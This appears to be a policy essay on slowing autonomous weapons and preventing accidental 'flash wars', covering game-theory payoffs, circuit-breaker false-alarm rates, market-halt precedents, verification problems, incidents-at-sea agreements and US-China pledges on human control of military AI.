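Repeated encounters can make slowness worthwhile even in the first game. Suppose each navy stays slow until it catches the other being fast, and then stays fast for good. A navy that cheats gets 4 points instead of 3 once, then 1 instead of 3 in every later encounter. Staying slow is the better choice if each navy always puts the chance of another encounter above one in three. This only works if each navy can detect the other's cheating.

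### Missile defense, patrols and swarms

Missile defense doesn't fit either game well. A ship with slow defenses may sink, but fast defenses pose little threat to an opponent who isn't attacking, provided they identify their targets correctly. Two navies with fast defenses could be as safe as two with slow ones, or safer. They have little reason to bargain over speed and more reason to avoid shooting down each other's patrol planes.

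Peacetime drone patrols are closer to the second game. Sinking a rival's patrol boat gains a navy very little and could start a war. The boats will probably meet again next week, so each navy has something to lose by cheating. If a navy waits and loses a boat as a result, it loses equipment but no sailors.

Offensive swarms at close range resemble the first game. In Altmann and Sauer's example, the swarm that waits may be destroyed within seconds. If leaders also expect war within hours, they have no future encounters in which restraint could benefit them. Slowing is therefore hardest to agree on for swarms in a crisis, when its supporters most want it, and easiest for patrols in calm times.

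The same boats can move from one game to the other as a crisis worsens, so governments would do better to agree on limits early. Keeping the swarms farther apart would also help, because a swarm that an opponent needs at least ten minutes to reach loses little by waiting thirty seconds.

### How often would a circuit breaker be right?

A circuit breaker seems to avoid part of this problem, because it slows weapons only when the fighting appears to be running out of control. But runaway engagements would be rare, and even a good detector of rare events produces mostly false alarms.

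Suppose that 1 engagement in 1,000 is running out of control. A trigger catches 90 percent of these, but also goes off in 2 percent of the others. In 100,000 engagements, 100 are running out of control and the trigger catches 90 of them. It also pauses 1,998 of the remaining 99,900. Only 90 of the 2,088 pauses, or about 4 percent, are warranted. In general, the warranted share is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

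where *b* is the share of engagements running out of control, *d* is the share of those that the trigger catches, and *f* is the false-alarm rate.

Whether 4 percent is acceptable depends on how much harm a pause does. The trigger causes about 22 needless pauses for each useful one, so it is worth having if an unchecked escalation would do more than 22 times the harm of a needless pause. Delaying an attack on a bridge by a minute would probably pass this test, but switching off a ship's missile defenses for a minute would not, because the ship could be sunk if a false alarm came during an attack. A crew that has sat through twenty needless pauses may also look for a way to disable the breaker.

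Engineers could improve the trigger by cutting its false alarm rate from 2 percent to 0.09 percent, which would make half of the pauses warranted. They could instead require two independent warning signs, each as reliable as the original trigger. About 67 percent of pauses would then be warranted, but the trigger would catch only 81 percent of the dangerous engagements. Two signs from the same radar network would not be independent, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

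A military could also activate the breaker only during a crisis. If 1 engagement in 20 were running out of control then, about 70 percent of pauses would be warranted. But someone would have to declare the crisis, and a rival might take the declaration as preparation for war.

All these rates are guesses, because no known flash war has taken place. Engineers would have to estimate how well a trigger works from simulations, whose designers decide what an escalation looks like.

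### Staying below the limit, or tripping it on purpose

Brown, Gould and Hamilton acknowledge that an aggressor who knows the limit can stay just under it. If a breaker activates at 20 attacks a minute, an aggressor can make 19 a minute, or 1,140 in an hour, without triggering a pause. A second limit of perhaps 200 attacks an hour would prevent this, but it would also interrupt ordinary battles more often.

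The opposite tactic, which Brown, Gould and Hamilton do not discuss, may be more dangerous. An army about to invade could release hundreds of cheap decoys. The defender's drones shoot at the decoys, the number of attacks passes the limit, and the breaker pauses the drones on both sides. The invader planned for this and relies on artillery and troops that the breaker doesn't cover. In a fifteen-minute pause, trucks traveling at 40 kilometers an hour advance 10 kilometers.

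A defender can make the breaker harder to exploit. The breaker could ignore shots at objects over the defender's own territory and let the defender keep firing at them during a pause, though this rule wouldn't settle which shots are exempt in waters that both governments claim. It could also halve the permitted rate of attack instead of stopping attacks completely, so an aggressor would gain less by tripping it. Keeping the limit secret would also help, but two governments that agree on a shared limit can't hide it from each other.

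### Halting a market and halting a war

A stock exchange can stop trading because it carries out every trade itself, and it can cancel trades made at absurd prices. In a war each side controls its own weapons, so either side can ignore a pause and fire, and an attack that sinks a ship cannot be undone.

Even if both governments want to stop fighting, they may be unable to reach all their weapons. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a drone without a radio link could keep fighting after leaders agree to a ceasefire. They compare this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in January 1815 because they had not heard that negotiators had signed a peace treaty.

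Exchanges have had mixed results even with their greater powers. On August 24, 2015, US shares plunged at the opening after a steep fall in China. The SEC later counted 1,278 trading pauses that day in 471 stocks and exchange-traded products, most of them funds that hold baskets of shares. With many shares paused or not yet trading, traders struggled to work out what the funds were worth. Some funds briefly fell by more than 30 percent, much further than the shares they held. Each pause followed the rules adopted after the 2010 crash, but so many separate pauses probably added to the confusion. Regulators later changed how exchanges restart trading after a pause.

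The market-wide halts did better in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. On March 9, 12, 16 and 18, the S&P 500 fell 7 percent, which triggered a 15-minute halt on every US stock exchange. Sellers had no open exchange to move to, and trading restarted without a repeat of the chaos of 2015. But on the first three days the index closed lower than when trading had stopped, and on March 16 it ended down 12 percent. The halts gave investors time to think, but the bad news was real and many still wanted to sell.

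A military pause would have the same limitation. It could interrupt a fight that software started by mistake, but it would only postpone one that a government wanted. The 2015 pauses also suggest that pausing some systems while others keep running can make it harder for people to tell what is happening. Brown, Gould and Hamilton avoid part of that problem by keeping surveillance running, but a commander could still struggle to understand a battle in which half the drones had stopped.

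### Why slower software is hard to verify

Satellites can't show how long a drone's software waits before firing, though they can photograph missile silos. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a CNAS workshop, which the charity helped to fund, on how the United States and China could avoid clashes between their drones. The workshop's organizers decided to treat remotely piloted and autonomous craft as one category, because the difference may lie only in the software, which nobody can check from a distance. Many piloted craft may also switch to autonomous operation when jamming cuts their link, so a rival might not see how they behave in that mode until a war had begun.

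Inspectors could read the code, but neither military would want to show an enemy how its weapons recognize targets. A technician could also load different software as soon as the inspectors left. Replacing software takes far less time than building a missile, so a single inspection would not reassure either military for long.

Horowitz and Scharre point out that other countries can still watch what a drone does, including whether it keeps its distance or fires first. Watching is a poor way to check a speed limit, however. If a drone boat takes 30 seconds to answer a warning shot, observers learn that it can wait, but it may still be able to fire in two seconds when its owner wants it to.

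Militaries could mark their autonomous craft with lights, paint or radio signals, but nothing would force them to mark the craft honestly. Many weapons also have several modes. Operators of automated weapons have sometimes misunderstood which mode their own weapon was in, as the officer did before a Patriot shot down the F-18, and a foreign captain looking at a colored light would find it even harder to tell.

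These problems may affect some countries more than others. Horowitz and Scharre note that democracies often comply more fully with agreements because their own bureaucracies check compliance. A limit that outsiders can't verify could therefore slow a democracy's weapons while a rival secretly kept its own fast. For similar reasons, Wallach has little confidence that a ban on autonomous weapons would work, but still wants international standards.

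Ideally, breaking a rule would hurt the country that broke it. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death. Breaking a rule that requires slow weapons has this effect in the second payoff game, once each side trusts the other, but not in the first.

### Fast defenses and slow attacks

Exempting local defense from a slowdown makes it safer to be slow. In the second game, suppose fast interceptors protect a slow fleet well enough to raise its score against a fast opponent from 0 to 0.8. For slowing to be the better choice, the navy then needs only about a 17 percent chance that its opponent will be slow too. If the interceptors raised the score above 1, the navy would do better with slow attack drones whatever its opponent did.

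The US review rules already exempt some local defenses, though those rules concern senior approval, not speed. Americans for Responsible Innovation would similarly exempt some defenses from its five-second minimum, including Trophy, which protects armored vehicles by destroying rockets within milliseconds. An exemption for systems that target munitions but not platforms is easy to apply to a rocket or a destroyer, but a drone that crashes into its target is both an aircraft and a munition. Good interceptors also help attackers, since an invasion fleet can use them to protect itself on the way.

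Another option is for autonomous weapons never to fire first, which Horowitz and Scharre call a "shoot-second" posture. A country could announce that its drone ships will fire only if someone fires at them, and hope that others make the same promise. Other navies could see whether the ships followed this rule, without inspecting any software. If everyone followed it and every sensor worked perfectly, no drone would start a fight.

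Sensors make mistakes. If a drone wrongly detects an attack once in 10,000 encounters, and the two navies' drones have 20 encounters a day, one will fire on a boat that hasn't attacked about every 500 days. The navies could reduce this risk by requiring a drone to wait until something has actually hit it or a neighboring drone. A patrol that waits would lose at most a few uncrewed boats, which a government may gladly accept to avoid a war. Waiting is more dangerous for a swarm that an enemy could destroy in one salvo, because it may have no drones left to return fire.

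Limits on weapons have sometimes held in war and sometimes failed. Submarines are an example of failure. Before the First World War, the rules of naval warfare limited which ships a warship could attack and required it to provide for the safety of their crews. A submarine had to surface to obey these rules, and its target could then ram or shoot it. Horowitz and Scharre describe how attempts to regulate submarines failed and the war led to unrestricted attacks. A rule that swarms must wait would expose them to attack in much the same way.

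China and India had more success with a limit on firearms along their disputed Himalayan border. Their agreements did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020, but soldiers on both sides generally did not use guns, which Horowitz and Scharre think probably reduced the number of deaths. Each side would have known at once if the other had started shooting, and a soldier facing clubs and stones risked less by holding fire than a submarine crew did by surfacing. The limit also held during a real fight, while most proposals for slowing autonomous weapons have not yet been tested in one.

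### Rules for encounters at sea and in the air

Horowitz and Scharre also suggest studying an "international autonomous incidents agreement," which would set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near other countries' forces. Governments would tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and officers could use a hotline to ask about a drone's behavior. Governments might also agree to keep autonomous craft out of certain areas, but the most dangerous areas are usually ones that two countries claim, and either might fear that staying out would weaken its claim.

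Their main model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. In the late 1960s, ships of the two navies bumped each other, and their aircraft flew dangerously close and made threatening moves. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States proposed talks in 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Smith explains in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions because they kept the talks practical and away from political attention. The two countries signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

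The agreement required ships to take steps to avoid collisions and to stay out of the other navy's formations. It also restricted harassment, set up ways to signal the presence of submarines, and provided for regular meetings to discuss problems. Neither navy had to give up a weapon or reveal how one worked, and captains could see for themselves whether the other side obeyed.

The two navies mostly kept the agreement, though in February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped an American cruiser and a destroyer in the Black Sea. Horowitz and Scharre refer to the agreement's perceived success in reducing the risk of accidental escalation, but its effect is hard to separate from that of better relations in the early 1970s. It is still the best precedent for rules between drones, because a drone boat can keep its distance as easily as a crewed one. Such rules don't slow the boat's software,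 but they reduce the sudden, ambiguous moves that might trigger it.

Agreements between the United States and China have a weaker record. A 1998 agreement set up regular military talks on safety at sea, and a 2014 memorandum added rules of behavior for encounters between ships and aircraft. Dangerous encounters continued despite both. According to the Founders Pledge notes, the 2014 definitions also seem to leave out uncrewed craft, so a drone boat could harass a ship without clearly breaking the rules. Closing that gap would be a modest step, and neither side would have to slow anything.

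The two militaries still discuss the rules. At a meeting in November, they reviewed how well they had followed them, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Crisis communication is less dependable. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that China suspended the military hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have made little use of it since. A pause that depends on leaders talking is much less useful if one side stops answering when tensions rise.

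CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communication. The work on crisis communication was still unfinished in mid-November. In Kommersant's *SCMP*, a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, sources blame the delay on disagreements among the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department over how much a memorandum should cover.

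### Promises to keep people in control

A country can adopt some limits without knowing what its rivals will do, because those limits put it at little disadvantage. In 2022 the US Department of Defense promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Greene (2023), in *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided*, calls this a valuable first step but warns that such promises depend on circumstances. The United States could make this one partly because it did not see its rivals automating their nuclear weapons.

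Horowitz and Scharre expect little harm if another country breaks such a promise, because most governments would want people to control their own nuclear weapons anyway. The exception is a government that fears an enemy will kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter to guard against this. Greene explains that once a person had activated it, sensors looked for signs of a nuclear attack. If the sensors detected an attack and the leadership did not answer, a designated official could launch the missiles. A government that trusted such a system might feel less pressure to launch on a doubtful warning, so giving it up could increase that pressure.

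In Lima in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary included the same point. The joint commitment did not provide for inspections or further talks, and it did not cover conventional weapons or the software used to warn and advise leaders.

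Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the two countries' statement on AI and nuclear weapons a starting point and the first of its kind between them (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He did not think either country was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, and he had no assurance that the next administration would continue the work.

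There is no public evidence that either country has broken the commitment, but an outsider could not easily tell. Keeping it has also required little of them, since neither was known to be planning to let AI decide. The commitment is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a limit on drones, where being slow could lose them a battle.

The United States has been less willing to support an international rule. In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the resolution as the assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in these systems. Voting against it doesn't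 break the Lima commitment, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Presidents Trump and Xi appeared to go further when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI remains under human control.

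Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI after the trip, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or timetable. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The word "major" matters because a person could approve the decision to send a fleet into the Taiwan Strait, and the fleet's drone boats could then open fire by themselves without either government having clearly broken the agreement.
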